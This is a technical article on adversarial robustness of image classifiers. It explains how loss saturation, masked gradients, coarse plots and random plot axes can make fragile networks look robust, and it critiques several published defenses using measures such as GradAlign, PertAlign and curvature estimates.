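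FGSM with cross-entropy reduced the same network's accuracy to 50.0% at ε = 64/255, while PGD left it at 100%. A one-step attack beating an iterative one is a well-known sign of masked gradients, but this result doesn't fully fit the explanation because it is unclear how FGSM perturbed images whose gradient was zero.

### The same network in cross-entropy and in logits

A plot can look flat or sloped depending on the loss it shows. Suppose a two-class network's logit gap falls steadily along some harmful direction as m(t) = 150 − 200t, where t is the distance from the image in units of ε.

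| t | Logit gap | Computed cross-entropy | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0 | Correct |
| 0.2 | 110 | 0 | Correct |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | Correct |
| 0.7 | 10 | 0.00005 | Correct |
| 0.8 | −10 | 10 | Wrong |
| 1 | −50 | 50 | Wrong |

Plotted in logits, the surface rises in a straight line, and a single FGSM step would climb it. In cross-entropy, it is flat for about two thirds of the way and then rises steeply. An attack that starts at the image can't move, because the gradient is zero until t reaches about 0.23. A random start rarely gets that far, since random noise hardly moves the image along any one harmful direction. A cross-entropy plot that stopped at ε/2 would look completely flat.

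The same contrast appears in attacks on a published CIFAR-10 defense, the network whose gradient Croce and Hein had found to be almost entirely zero. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked it with 100 steps of PGD in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. Its accuracy was 81.30% on unaltered images, 79.12% under attack with cross-entropy, and 40.07% with the logit margin.

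Sriramanan and colleagues' GAMA attack also uses a margin, but it left the network 79.69% accurate. GAMA computes its margin from probabilities, which also saturate. With two classes, the probability margin is 1 − 2p_w, where p_w is the wrong class's probability. As the logit gap m grows, the margin's slope shrinks in proportion to e⁻ᵐ, and the margin eventually rounds to 1.

On an unsaturated network, the probability margin can be the better loss to attack with. When Sriramanan's team attacked a TRADES network with 100 steps of PGD, the network's accuracy was 55.61% with cross-entropy, 54.19% with the logit margin and 53.94% with the probability margin.

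Another remedy keeps cross-entropy but rescales the logits before every step. Dividing the logits by the gap between the two largest makes the new gap 1, and this reduced the CIFAR-10 defense's accuracy to 40.15%. Yu and colleagues also derived the scale that maximizes the gradient relative to rounding error. For two classes, their formula gives a gap of about 1.28, but on most networks this improved the attack by less than 0.1 percentage points over a gap of 1.

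They also attribute cross-entropy's weaker results on other networks to rounding. This explanation is less convincing, because rescaling also changes how much weight the gradient gives each wrong class. Running the original attack in 64-bit arithmetic would separate the two effects.

### Cross-entropy and GAMA surfaces

Sriramanan and colleagues plotted cross-entropy and the GAMA loss side by side for three CIFAR-10 networks, one trained on FGSM examples, one on PGD examples and one with their own single-step method, GAT. The GAMA loss is the probability margin plus 25 times the squared-distance term described earlier.

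With cross-entropy loss, the FGSM-trained network's surface was convoluted and the other two networks' surfaces were smooth. With the GAMA loss, all three surfaces were smoother, most noticeably the FGSM-trained network's. The team thought this smoothness partly explained why GAMA is a stronger attack.

The added distance term probably dominates those plots, since it can reach 50 while the probability margin ranges from −1 to 1. GAMA also phases this term out over the first 25 of its 100 steps, so the plotted surface represents only the start of the attack. The term also doesn't help on a saturated plateau, where the probabilities don't change and the distance stays at zero.

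Twenty steps of PGD with cross-entropy had already reduced the FGSM-trained network to 0% accuracy, so the smoother surface wasn't needed to break it. GAMA made more difference on the GAT network, whose cross-entropy surface looked smooth. Its accuracy was 53.08% under 500 steps of PGD with cross-entropy and 47.76% under GAMA. A smooth cross-entropy plot therefore doesn't show that cross-entropy is the best loss to use in an attack.

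### Telling a saturated plateau from real robustness

A plot may be flat because of the axis chosen, so the axis is the first thing to check. If the cross-entropy gradient is exactly zero, the sign-gradient direction is also zero, so moving along it doesn't change the image and the plot is flat along that axis whatever the network does. Computing the direction from the logit margin avoids this problem. A random direction is a poor substitute because the loss usually varies little along random axes, even in fragile networks.

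Plotting the logit margin as the height also avoids saturation. Dividing the margin by its value at the original image removes the effect of logit scale, so the surface starts at 1 and reaches 0 at the decision boundary. If it falls to 0 within the ε-ball, the network is fragile and the flat cross-entropy was an artifact of saturation. If it stays well above 0 in every direction that strong attacks follow, the flatness may reflect real robustness.

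Higher precision is a useful test of whether rounding is responsible. These are the approximate logit gaps at which each number format fails for two classes:

| Format | Loss rounds to zero above | Gradient vanishes above |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 5.5 | 87 |
| 16-bit (fp16) | 7.6 | 17 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 104, or 87 without subnormals |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 745 |

Converting a trained network to 64-bit arithmetic doesn't require retraining. For the ballot image with a gap of 97.8, this would restore the wrong class's share of the gradient, but the loss would still round to zero and the plot would stay flat. The program can recover the loss too by using log1p, a standard function that computes log(1 + z) accurately when z is tiny. Barron and colleagues use it to correct both the loss and the missing share of the gradient. When the gap m is large, the logarithm of the corrected loss is almost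 exactly −m, so plotting the loss on a logarithmic scale shows the same slope as plotting the logits.

Multiplying the logits by 1,000 turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 1,000, whose exponential is outside the range of even 64-bit numbers. Dividing the logits by a constant takes less computation than using 64-bit numbers, and it works at any scale.

Widening the plot beyond ε helps locate the boundary. Along a harmful direction, a saturated network's cross-entropy stays at zero and then climbs abruptly, and it matters whether the climb begins inside the ε-ball. For the ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles, the repaired attack found no errors at 8/255, errors on 7.9% of images at 32/255 and on half of them at 64/255. The cross-entropy attack found none at any distance.

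## Numbers that measure what the plots show

A loss plot covers one image, and readers have to judge even ten plots by eye. A program can compute a number for every test image, which can then be averaged over thousands of images and compared between networks. Tramèr's approximation ratio was an early example. Most later measures estimate local linearity, which is how well the gradient at one point predicts the loss elsewhere in the ε-ball.

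### The largest error of the linear prediction

On a linear loss surface, moving from x to x + δ would change the loss by exactly δ·∇ₓL(x), the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient entry. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the largest departure from this prediction:

γ(ε, x) = maximum over δ in the ε-ball of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇ₓL(x)|

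For the toy catastrophic overfitting curve, L(t) = 0.2 + 3t(1 − t), the linear approximation at t = 0 is 0.2 + 3t, so the error is 3t². This error is largest at the full FGSM step, t = 1, so γ along this line is 3.

For a real network, Qin's team searched for γ with 50 steps of PGD, which takes about 50 gradients per image. If the search stops at a local maximum below the highest one, the estimate of γ is too small and the surface looks more linear than it is.

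The team tracked γ while adversarially training CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 with different numbers of PGD steps. γ was around 10 with one or two steps and around 0.1 with four or more. A ten-class network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.3, so an error of 10 makes the linear prediction useless.

A small γ also limits how much an attack can achieve. For every permitted δ,

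|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ₓL(x)| + γ(ε, x)

Suppose the loss at x is 0.2 and the right-hand side never exceeds 0.3. The loss then stays below ln 2 throughout the ball, so there are no adversarial examples. This would be a proof if γ were exact, but PGD can underestimate it. The bound can also be very loose. On the toy curve, it allows the loss to rise by 6, but the actual rise is 0.75.

### The change of the gradient over a short step

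A cheaper approach is to check how quickly the gradient itself changes. The Hessian H contains this information for every direction, but for a CIFAR-10 image it has 3,072 × 3,072 entries. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, instead estimate its effect along one direction z from two gradients a distance h apart:

Hz ≈ [∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)] / h

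Each new direction requires computing one more gradient. On the toy curve the slope is 3 − 6t, so the result is −6 for any h.

On a real network, the choice of h matters. Most networks use ReLU, which makes the logits piecewise linear functions of the image. Within one piece, the logits' second derivatives are zero, even if neighboring pieces meet at sharp angles. If h is very small, the measurement can stay inside one piece and miss the bends that an attack would cross.

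The measured curvature also depends on the direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli's team computed all the eigenvalues of H, which give the curvature along its principal directions, for 100 test images. Only a few were large, so a random direction mostly misses the strongly curved ones. The gradient is a better choice. Its average cosine similarity with the direction of greatest curvature, ignoring sign, was 0.43 in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after the team fine-tuned that network on adversarial examples. For two random directions, it would be close to 0.

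Fine-tuning also sharply reduced the curvature and made the gradient more informative. At ε = 4/255, the original network was 38.0% accurate under FGSM but only 0.2% accurate under 20 steps of PGD. After fine-tuning, it was 61.0% accurate under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD, so an attack using one gradient was nearly as effective as one using twenty.

Both γ and the gradient change depend on the size of the logits. Dividing every logit by 1,000 leaves the network's predictions unchanged but brings the loss close to ln K everywhere, so both measures fall almost to zero. A saturated network can also get a perfect score, because the gradient is zero at both ends of the step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues themselves warn that small gradients can give a false sense of robustness.

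### The angle between two gradients

Comparing only the directions of two gradients removes most of this dependence on scale. Andriushchenko and Flammarion define gradient alignment as the average cosine similarity between the gradient at x and the gradient at a random point in the ε-ball:

GradAlign = E[ cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η)) ]

Each entry of η is uniform between −ε and ε. The value is 1 if the loss is linear across the ball and about 0 if the gradients are nearly orthogonal.

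Teymourian and colleagues replace the random point with the point where the training attack lands. Their measure, PertAlign, starts at x′ = x + η and compares the gradients before and after the attack step δ:

PertAlign = cos(∇ₓL(x′), ∇ₓL(x′ + δ))

Like SORA's step-size estimate, PertAlign costs almost nothing extra during single-step training.

With two classes, rescaling the logits changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so both cosines stay the same unless rounding changes them. If either gradient is exactly zero, the cosine is undefined. Computing it from the logit margin avoids this problem.

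| Measure | Gradients per image | Value on the toy curve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest linear error, γ | About 50 | 3 |
| Gradient change per unit step | 2 for one direction | −6 |
| GradAlign | 2 for one random point | 0 on average |
| PertAlign | 2, both already computed in training | −1 |

PertAlign is −1 because the slope reverses from 3 at t = 0 to −3 at t = 1. For GradAlign, a random point between 0 and 1 is equally likely to land on the rising or the falling half of the curve, so the cosine averages 0.

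### How PertAlign depends on the Hessian

After a short step of length α in direction v, the gradient g becomes approximately g + αHv. The part of αHv that is parallel to g makes the gradient longer or shorter, and the part orthogonal to g turns it. The angle of the turn is about α‖(Hv)⊥‖/‖g‖, where ⊥ marks the orthogonal part. For a small angle θ, 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2, which gives the relation that Teymourian and colleagues prove:

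1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) · ‖(Hv)⊥‖² / ‖g‖²

Doubling a short step therefore quadruples the drop in alignment. Curvature along the gradient has no effect on the cosine until the slope changes sign. On the toy curve, the slope at t = 0.4 is only a fifth of its starting value, but the cosine is still 1. At t = 0.6 the slope has changed sign and the cosine is −1. In a real network the gradient also turns sideways, and in the team's experiments PertAlign dropped toward 0 when training collapsed.

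The earlier two-direction example shows why a random comparison point can help. The gradient at the original image is (0.5, 0). Half a step along that gradient, the gradient is (0.1, 0), and its cosine with the original is 1. At the sideways point (0, 0.25), the gradient is (0.5, 0.6) and the cosine is 0.64, which reveals some of the curvature toward the wall.

In high dimensions, the attack direction is usually the more sensitive choice because curvature is concentrated in a few directions that attacks tend to follow. Teymourian's team gives this as the reason GradAlign was often higher than PertAlign in its experiments. The difference disappeared when training collapsed, which suggests the surface had become sharply curved in almost every direction.

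### Tracking a collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured alignment on test images while training a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, the network's PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% and its FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped at the same time.

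To look for a cause, the researchers reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small random noise. Setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. In deep networks, they couldn't find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

They also added a penalty on low alignment, λ(1 − GradAlign), to the training loss. Without the penalty, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 worked only up to ε = 6/255. Wong's random start extended this to 9/255, but accuracy under PGD was 0% at 10/255. With the penalty, FGSM training didn't collapse at any ε up to 16/255, or in further tests at 24/255 and 32/255. This is stronger evidence than the matching drops, because they changed alignment directly and the collapse went away. Training with the penalty was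 about three times slower than FGSM training because it must differentiate through a gradient.

For an early warning, the order of events within an epoch matters. Teymourian and colleagues recorded several measures during one FGSM run on CIFAR-10:

| Measure | When it reacted |
|---|---|
| GradAlign and PertAlign | Began to fall around batch 3775 |
| ELLE | Began to rise around batch 3775 but peaked much later |
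| FGSM and PGD accuracy | Visibly parted around batch 3825 |
| Share of abnormal adversarial examples | Rose after the accuracies had parted |

ELLE picks two random points in the ε-ball and compares the loss at a point on the line between them with the value linearly interpolated from the losses at the two ends. This takes three loss values and no gradients. On the toy curve, with endpoints at t = 0 and t = 1, the loss at the midpoint is 0.95 and the interpolated value is 0.2.

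A lead of 50 batches would give a training program time to switch to a stronger attack. But these batch numbers come from reading the curves afterward. A working alarm would also need a threshold and a count of how often it goes off during healthy training.

### Grading how much a network masks its gradients

Most checks for masking give a yes-or-no answer. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, looked for a graded scale by computing five measures on 25 CIFAR-10 networks:

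- The size of the loss gradient.
- The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations.
- PGD collinearity, which is the average cosine similarity between the perturbations from consecutive PGD iterations.
- The error of a linear prediction of the predicted class's logit, divided by the logit's actual size.
- The cosine similarity between the gradient at the image and the gradient at the nearest decision boundary found by DeepFool.

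Gomes judged each measure by how closely it tracked the gap between a network's accuracy under FGSM and its accuracy under a stronger attack, either PGD or AutoAttack. The two measures based on PGD directions tracked these gaps best, and the DeepFool measure did worst. The next table shows some of the results, all at ε = 8/255.

| Network | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
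| Undefended ResNet-18 | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 |
| FGSM-trained, after a collapse | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 |
| Clipped weight gradients | 54.0% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 0.12 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 39.0% | 0.45 |
| PGD-trained | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% | 0.72 |

One weakness of the scale is that an undefended network scores as badly as a collapsed one, because its surface is also highly curved. Nobody would mistake the undefended network for a robust one, since PGD breaks it completely. A low cosine therefore means that one gradient is a poor guide, which is common in networks with no defense.

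The cosine can also look good when PGD fails, which is a more serious weakness for an evaluator. Adversarial Interpolation, a published defense, was 73.5% accurate under PGD but 39.0% under AutoAttack, so PGD badly overestimated its robustness. Yet its cosine of 0.45 was far better than that of the collapsed network, which PGD broke easily. The measure uses PGD's result as the correct direction, so it can be high when FGSM and PGD both find the same bad direction. The gradient's size helped even less, since it was almost the same for Adversarial Interpolation (0.022) as for the PGD-trained network (0.020).

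Gomes acknowledges that scores vary with the network's architecture, so each architecture needs a robust network as a reference. The measures also partly overlap with the FGSM–PGD accuracy gap used to judge them, because a low FGSM–PGD cosine and a large accuracy gap are both signs that the one-step attack moved in the wrong direction.

### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Zou, Singelée and colleagues used plots and gradient measures together in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) to explain why classifiers trained with reinforcement learning were unexpectedly accurate under attack. During training, the classifiers guessed a class and received a reward of 1 if the guess was right, instead of minimizing cross-entropy on the correct label. Half of these guesses were uniformly random. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way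 was 55.77% accurate under 250 steps of PGD, compared with 5.00% for the same design with ordinary training.

The team plotted the loss around one image, along the attack direction and an orthogonal direction. The surface was flatter for the network trained by reinforcement learning, which could have meant either robustness or masked gradients.

The gradient measures were more informative. During the PGD attack, the cosine similarity between successive gradients was about 0.8 for the ordinary network and about −0.2 for the other. A negative value means that consecutive steps partly undo each other, as can happen when an attack bounces around a narrow peak. The other network's gradient was also smaller, at about 0.1 compared with 0.6 for the ordinary network. Zou's team counts this as a second obstacle, but their PGD normalizes every gradient before stepping, so a small gradient doesn't shorten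 its steps.

Other attacks removed almost all of the advantage:

| Attack on the six-layer network | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, Euclidean distance 7 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| Examples made on the ordinary network, distance 7 | 5.81% | 8.29% |
| PGD, pixel changes up to 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| PGD, pixel changes up to 16/255 | 0.29% | 4.18% |
| Targeted APGD, from AutoAttack | 13.58% | 13.73% |
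| Square Attack | 11.6% | 11.96% |

The transferred examples were far more effective than examples made with the network's own gradients, which is a classic sign of masking. The adversarial examples in the fourth row change each of 3,072 pixel values by at most 16/255, so each lies within a Euclidean distance of 3.5 from its original image. Because this is well within distance 7, the network's true robust accuracy at distance 7 can't be much above 4%, and the 55.77% figure mostly reflects the failure of one attack.

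Zou and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning hides adversarial examples without removing them. Combining it with adversarial training worked better, with 35.4% accuracy under targeted APGD compared with 21.77% for adversarial training alone. The combination also did better under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, so the gain is harder to explain by masking.

The study also shows that these numbers transfer poorly between settings. Successive gradients of an ordinary network had a cosine of about 0.8 in the study, while Gomes measured a PGD collinearity of 0.04 for an undefended ResNet-18. The formulas are similar, but the networks, distances and step sizes differ, so a fixed cutoff from one study would give wrong answers in the other.

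### Averages, samples and training targets

An average can hide the few images with low alignment, which are the ones worth plotting. If alignment is 0.99 on 95% of images and 0 on the rest, the average is 0.94, almost the same as the 0.95 that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded before their network collapsed. A histogram, or the value for the worst few percent of images, would show the difference.

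Sampling can also make GradAlign miss a sharp bend in the loss within a single ε-ball. A uniformly random neighbor of a CIFAR-10 image typically lies only about 1% of the way to the edge along any particular sign direction, so GradAlign will rarely sample a point beyond a bend that occurs far along one harmful direction.

PertAlign uses a better direction but compares only the two ends of the step. The rippled curve from the logit-pairing example, L(t) = 0.2 + t + 0.1 sin(8πt), has a slope of 3.5 at both t = 0 and t = 1, so PertAlign for a full step is a perfect 1. Yet the curve slopes downward over 37% of the distance and traps PGD if its steps are small. The largest linear error, γ, detects the problem. The gradient at t = 0 predicts a loss of 3.7 at t = 1, but the actual loss is 1.2, so γ is 2.5.

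These measures are weaker evidence when a network has been trained on them. CURE, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built from their curvature estimate, penalizes changes in the gradient over a short step. In Gomes's tests of 11 published defenses, the CURE network had the highest FGSM–PGD cosine, 0.77, and the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack, 33.5%. The high cosine correctly indicated little masking, since the network's accuracy was only 7 points higher under FGSM than under AutoAttack. But CURE made the loss surface easy to follow without moving the decision boundary as far from the inputs as other defenses did.

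A penalty can also fail to produce the property it targets. Teymourian's team tried five strengths of the GradAlign penalty on PathMNIST, and the best network was only 8.65% accurate under PGD. They reported accuracy but not alignment for these networks, so it's unclear whether the gradients stayed misaligned or the network was fragile despite aligned gradients.

Qin and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on both γ and the predicted change in loss, then tested them with increasingly strong attacks. The table shows accuracy at ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and activation function.

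| Training | Weak attack | Strong attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| Penalty on γ | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |
| TRADES | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |

The network with the penalty lost 3.1 points between the weakest and strongest attacks, while the adversarially trained one lost 8.0 and fell from first place to last. These results support the claim that the penalty reduced masking. A low γ alone would not have supported it, because the training had optimized for a low γ. TRADES lost only 2.2 points without any direct penalty on γ, so a network can also lose little under stronger attacks without being trained on γ.

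## How a two-dimensional slice can mislead

A loss plot is more detailed than an average, but it covers only one plane in a space with thousands of dimensions. Most planes contain little that an attacker could use, so even a vulnerable network can produce a smooth, flat plot. Several recent papers have offered such plots as evidence that a defense works.

### How little a random direction shows

Let g be the loss gradient at an image with d pixel values. Along the sign-gradient direction, the absolute values of g's entries all add up, but along a random sign direction the entries get random signs and mostly cancel. The slope there averages zero, and its typical size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If every entry has the same size c, then

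typical random slope / sign-gradient slope = c√d / (c·d) = 1/√d

For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and the ratio is about 1.8%. Suppose the loss rises steadily by 3 along the sign-gradient direction, which cuts the true class's probability to about a twentieth of its original value. Over the same distance in a random sign direction, the loss typically changes by only about 0.05.

Real gradients are uneven, which weakens the effect somewhat. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the ratio is about 2.3%, and if only 100 pixel values matter, all equally, it is 10%. With equal entries, only about 1 random sign direction in 30 million has at least a tenth of the full slope.

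Along random directions, curvature shrinks faster than slope as the number of input dimensions, d, grows. The curvature along a direction u of length 1 is uᵀHu, where H is the Hessian. Averaged over random directions, this equals the sum of H's eigenvalues divided by d. If d is 3,072 and H has one eigenvalue of 1,000 and the rest are zero, the average curvature is 1,000/3,072, or about 0.33.

The next table compares two hypothetical cases in which the loss rises by 3 in the most harmful direction, one from a steady slope and the other entirely from curvature in that one direction. It shows the typical change from slope and the average change from curvature over the same distance in a random direction.

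| Images | Pixel values | Change from slope | Change from curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.11 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.008 | 0.00002 |

Positive and negative curvature can also cancel. If one eigenvalue is 1,000 and another is −1,000, the average is zero, and a surface that bends sharply in two directions looks almost flat in most random plots.

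*Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* describes the same averaging in random plots over a network's weights. The same geometry applies to inputs, but the consequences differ because an attacker needs only one harmful direction, while someone studying training may want to know how the loss behaves in a typical direction.

Random testing has the same weakness. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in a billion trials. A 41-by-41 grid has only 1,681 points, all in the same plane.

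Random axes can still reveal roughness that is present in nearly every direction. For example, the jumps in the k-winners-take-all network were obvious along a single random line.

### Images, grids and color scales

The loss plot around one image is weak evidence about a whole test set. Suppose that 10% of images have a visible defect in the chosen plane. A researcher who plots one randomly chosen image will miss the problem 90% of the time, and one who plots eight will miss it 43% of the time. Getting the chance of missing it below 5% takes 29 images. These figures hold only if the researcher picks the images at random, without looking at the plots first.

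A second group of images worth plotting is those on which attacks give different results. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image, since there should be very few images on which a gradient-free attack succeeds and a gradient-based one fails. On those images, something has made the gradient misleading, and the successful attack provides a direction to plot that leads to a misclassification.

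A coarse grid can do more than miss a narrow feature. It can replace a bumpy surface with a convincing smooth one. Take the rippled curve from the logit-pairing example:

L(t) = 0.2 + t + 0.1 sin(8πt)

With a point every 0.25, the plot is a straight line because every point falls where the ripple is zero. With a point every 0.2, the recorded losses are 0.20, 0.30, 0.54, 0.86, 1.10 and 1.20, which look like a gentle S-shaped slope with none of the curve's four peaks.

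A finer grid would reveal the ripples, and so would comparing the plot's slope with the gradient. The slope between the first two points on the 0.2 grid is 0.52, but the gradient at t = 0 is 3.5. A large mismatch means that the loss changes between the grid points in ways the plot doesn't show.

Color scales can also mislead, because plotting software usually fits them to the range of the data. A surface that varies by 0.00004 can then look as dramatic as one that varies by 4. Using the same scale for every network fixes this but can hide small features. If an undefended network's loss rises by 30, a bump of 0.5 on a defended network's surface covers only a sixtieth of the scale. The safest approach is to show each surface on both a shared scale and its own.

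### Averages that remove detail

Averaging the loss surfaces of many images to avoid relying on one example can erase the defect. Suppose every image has a bump of height 1 that covers a tenth of the attack's path, at a different place for each image. The average surface is then raised by about 0.1 along the whole path and has no bump. Separate small plots for each image would show the bump every time.

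It is legitimate to average the loss over a randomized defense's draws, but the plot should use the same number of draws as the attack. If the plot averages 128 draws and the attack averages 5, the random error in the attack's estimate is about five times as large as in the plot. The plotted surface can then look easy to climb even though the attack makes little progress, and the attack needs more draws.

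### Axes that depend on the attack

Using the network's own gradient as an axis avoids the weak slope of a random direction, but it works best when the gradient is reliable. Squaring Gomes's FGSM–PGD cosines roughly estimates the share of the PGD perturbation's squared length that lies along the FGSM direction. That share is about half for the PGD-trained network but only 0.5% for the collapsed one. A plot along the FGSM direction would therefore leave out nearly all of the perturbation that broke the second network.

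Such a plot can still expose masking if the surface is visibly curved or bumpy along the misleading gradient direction, as it was in the collapsed networks that Kim's team plotted. It is less helpful if the surface is smooth in that direction and moving along it doesn't cause a misclassification.

An axis toward a known adversarial example has the opposite problem. It shows the harmful region, but a researcher can draw it only after some attack has succeeded, when the image is already known to be vulnerable. The plot can then help explain why another attack failed. A plot would be most useful when every attack has failed, but then the researcher has no such axis.

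A plot can also mislead if its axis is the direction found by a failed attack. If PGD went the wrong way, the loss will look flat along its path for the same reason that the measured accuracy is high, so the plot and the accuracy aren't independent evidence of robustness. Using another network's gradient as the axis avoids this problem. The direction found by a gradient-free attack can also be used, even if that attack didn't cause an error, as long as it raised the loss more than PGD did.

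### A nearly flat surface along two random axes

Guesmi and Shafique offered a smooth loss plot as evidence that DRIFT, their randomized ImageNet defense, does not mask gradients. The plot has several of these problems. Its loss varies by only 4 to 5 × 10⁻⁵ along two random directions of length 1.

Their other measurements show how much variation to expect. For one defended classifier, the loss gradient had a median length of 1.67, and 90% of the images had values between 0.44 and 5.72. Each image has 150,528 pixel values, so a gradient of length 1.67 has a typical slope of 1.67/√150,528 ≈ 0.0043 along a random direction of length 1. The plot is 6/255 wide, so the loss should change by about 0.0001 along each axis, or about 0.00003 for a gradient of length 0.44. The plotted variation is therefore close to what an ordinary gradient would produce.

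The same gradient, with a length of 1.67, would raise the loss by about 10 along the attack's path within the permitted perturbation of 4/255, assuming the gradient's entries are equal in size and the loss is linear. A plot of the same network's loss could therefore show it varying by 0.0001 or by 10, depending on the axes and range.

The loss surfaces of a network with healthy gradients and one with a saturated loss would probably look alike at the scale of the plot. The numbers on the color bar might differ, but the paper shows no other network's surface for comparison. The measured gradient lengths are better evidence against saturation than the plot.

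Guesmi and Shafique also checked the gradient against the actual change in the loss along random directions of length 1. The median mismatch was between 0.005 and 0.008, depending on the distance moved, which they considered small. But the typical slope along such a direction is only about 0.0043, so the mismatch is at least as large as the slope they were checking. This doesn't prove that the gradient is misleading, because the error may come from the approximation they used to compute the gradient, which treats the defense's filters as if they left the image unchanged. Repeating the check along the gradient, where the slope is hundreds of times larger, would be much more informative.

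Some of their attack results do count against masking. Attacks that used the filters' real gradients lowered accuracy further than attacks that ignored them (56.74% compared with 64.17% on one classifier), so those gradients carry useful information. Other results suggest that the main attack was too weak. It averaged 5 random draws per step, and a separate test with more draws gave these accuracies:

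| ε | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

At 4/255, accuracy still fell by nearly 6 percentage points between 10 and 20 draws. The defense applies one of four filters at random each time it runs. If all four are equally likely, 5 draws miss about one of them on average. An attack could compute the gradient through each filter once and average the four exactly, which would take fewer gradients per step than the main attack. The accuracy that would remain is unknown, but plotting each filter's loss surface along that averaged gradient would give better evidence of it than the random plane does.

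### A plane is not a brute-force search

*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024) describes a defense that runs an already trained network twice. The first run, on a slightly noisy copy of the image, produces a provisional class. The second run switches off all the neurons in a late layer except those most important to that class. The defense is based on the idea that successful attacks shift activity from neurons that support the true class to neurons that support a wrong one.

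Kulkarni and Weng plotted the loss over the ε-ball along the sign-gradient direction and a direction orthogonal to it. The surfaces were smooth, and the loss was highest along the gradient. They concluded that gradients weren't masked, since "even a brute-force search" of the ball found no higher loss.

The plot sampled its plane thoroughly. Unlike DRIFT's, it covered the full range of an attack and included the original network for comparison. But a plane is a tiny part of the ball. A brute-force search that tried only the two extremes of each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image would check 2³⁰⁷² combinations, or about 10⁹²⁵, and a plane spanned by two sign directions contains only four of them.

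Their nine attacks on the defense show what a plane can miss. Six of the attacks computed perturbations on the original network and transferred them to the defended one. The next table gives results for a large CIFAR-10 network. In the last column, an image counts as robust only if it withstood all nine attacks.

| Defense at test time | AutoAttack on the defended network | Worst case over nine attacks |
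|---|---|---|
| None | 56.17% | 56.12% |
| Switching off neurons, no noise | 59.00% | 56.12% |
| Switching off neurons, with noise | 60.26% | 57.46% |

Without the noise, the defense seemed to add 2.8 percentage points, but the transferred attacks removed the entire gain. The attack on the defended network had missed adversarial examples that were easy to find on the original one. With the noise, about a third of the apparent gain remained. For the smaller network in the plot, the gain shrank from 2.3 points to 0.9.

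One possible cause is the softmax that sets the provisional class. It divides the logits by a temperature of 0.01, so a gap of 1 between two logits becomes a gap of 100, close to where 32-bit gradients vanish. An attack through the defense would then get almost no information about how to change the provisional class. The loss surface could be smooth wherever that class stays the same and change abruptly where it switches. A plane that doesn't include a switch would then show no sign of masked gradients.

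Kulkarni and Weng used other checks besides the plot. A stronger version of AutoAttack, with twice as many steps and ten restarts for its main attack, lowered the smaller network's accuracy only from 54.81% to 53.87%. Square Attack was less effective than the full AutoAttack, and accuracy fell to 0.71% at ε = 32/255. These checks suggest that any remaining masking is mild, and the worst-case results support a small real gain.

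### Flatness as a sign of robustness

Two papers from 2025 cite a flatter loss surface in their plots as evidence that a new training method makes a network more robust.

The method in You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, replaces the loss in fast adversarial training. If z holds the logits for the original image and z̃ those for the attacked one, the new loss is

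L(z) + (z̃ − z) · ∇L(z) + ¼‖z̃ − z‖²

where ∇L(z) is the gradient with respect to the logits. This is never less than the ordinary loss at the attacked image, because cross-entropy is convex in the logits and its curvature there is at most ½. Training that pushes down the upper bound therefore limits the ordinary loss too.

You and Lee applied a new loss to the checkpoint method that Kim's team developed, then plotted the classifier's loss around one CIFAR-10 image, along the gradient and a random direction. The 50 × 50 grid ran from 0 to 8/255 on each axis. The surface was much flatter with the new loss, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 37.22% to 41.53%.

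They acknowledge that one image gives a limited view, so they also computed the Hessian's largest eigenvalue for 1,000 test images. The average was generally smaller for networks trained with the new loss. This is the strongest evidence for their interpretation, because the largest eigenvalue measures curvature in the direction where it is greatest, which a random axis would almost certainly miss.

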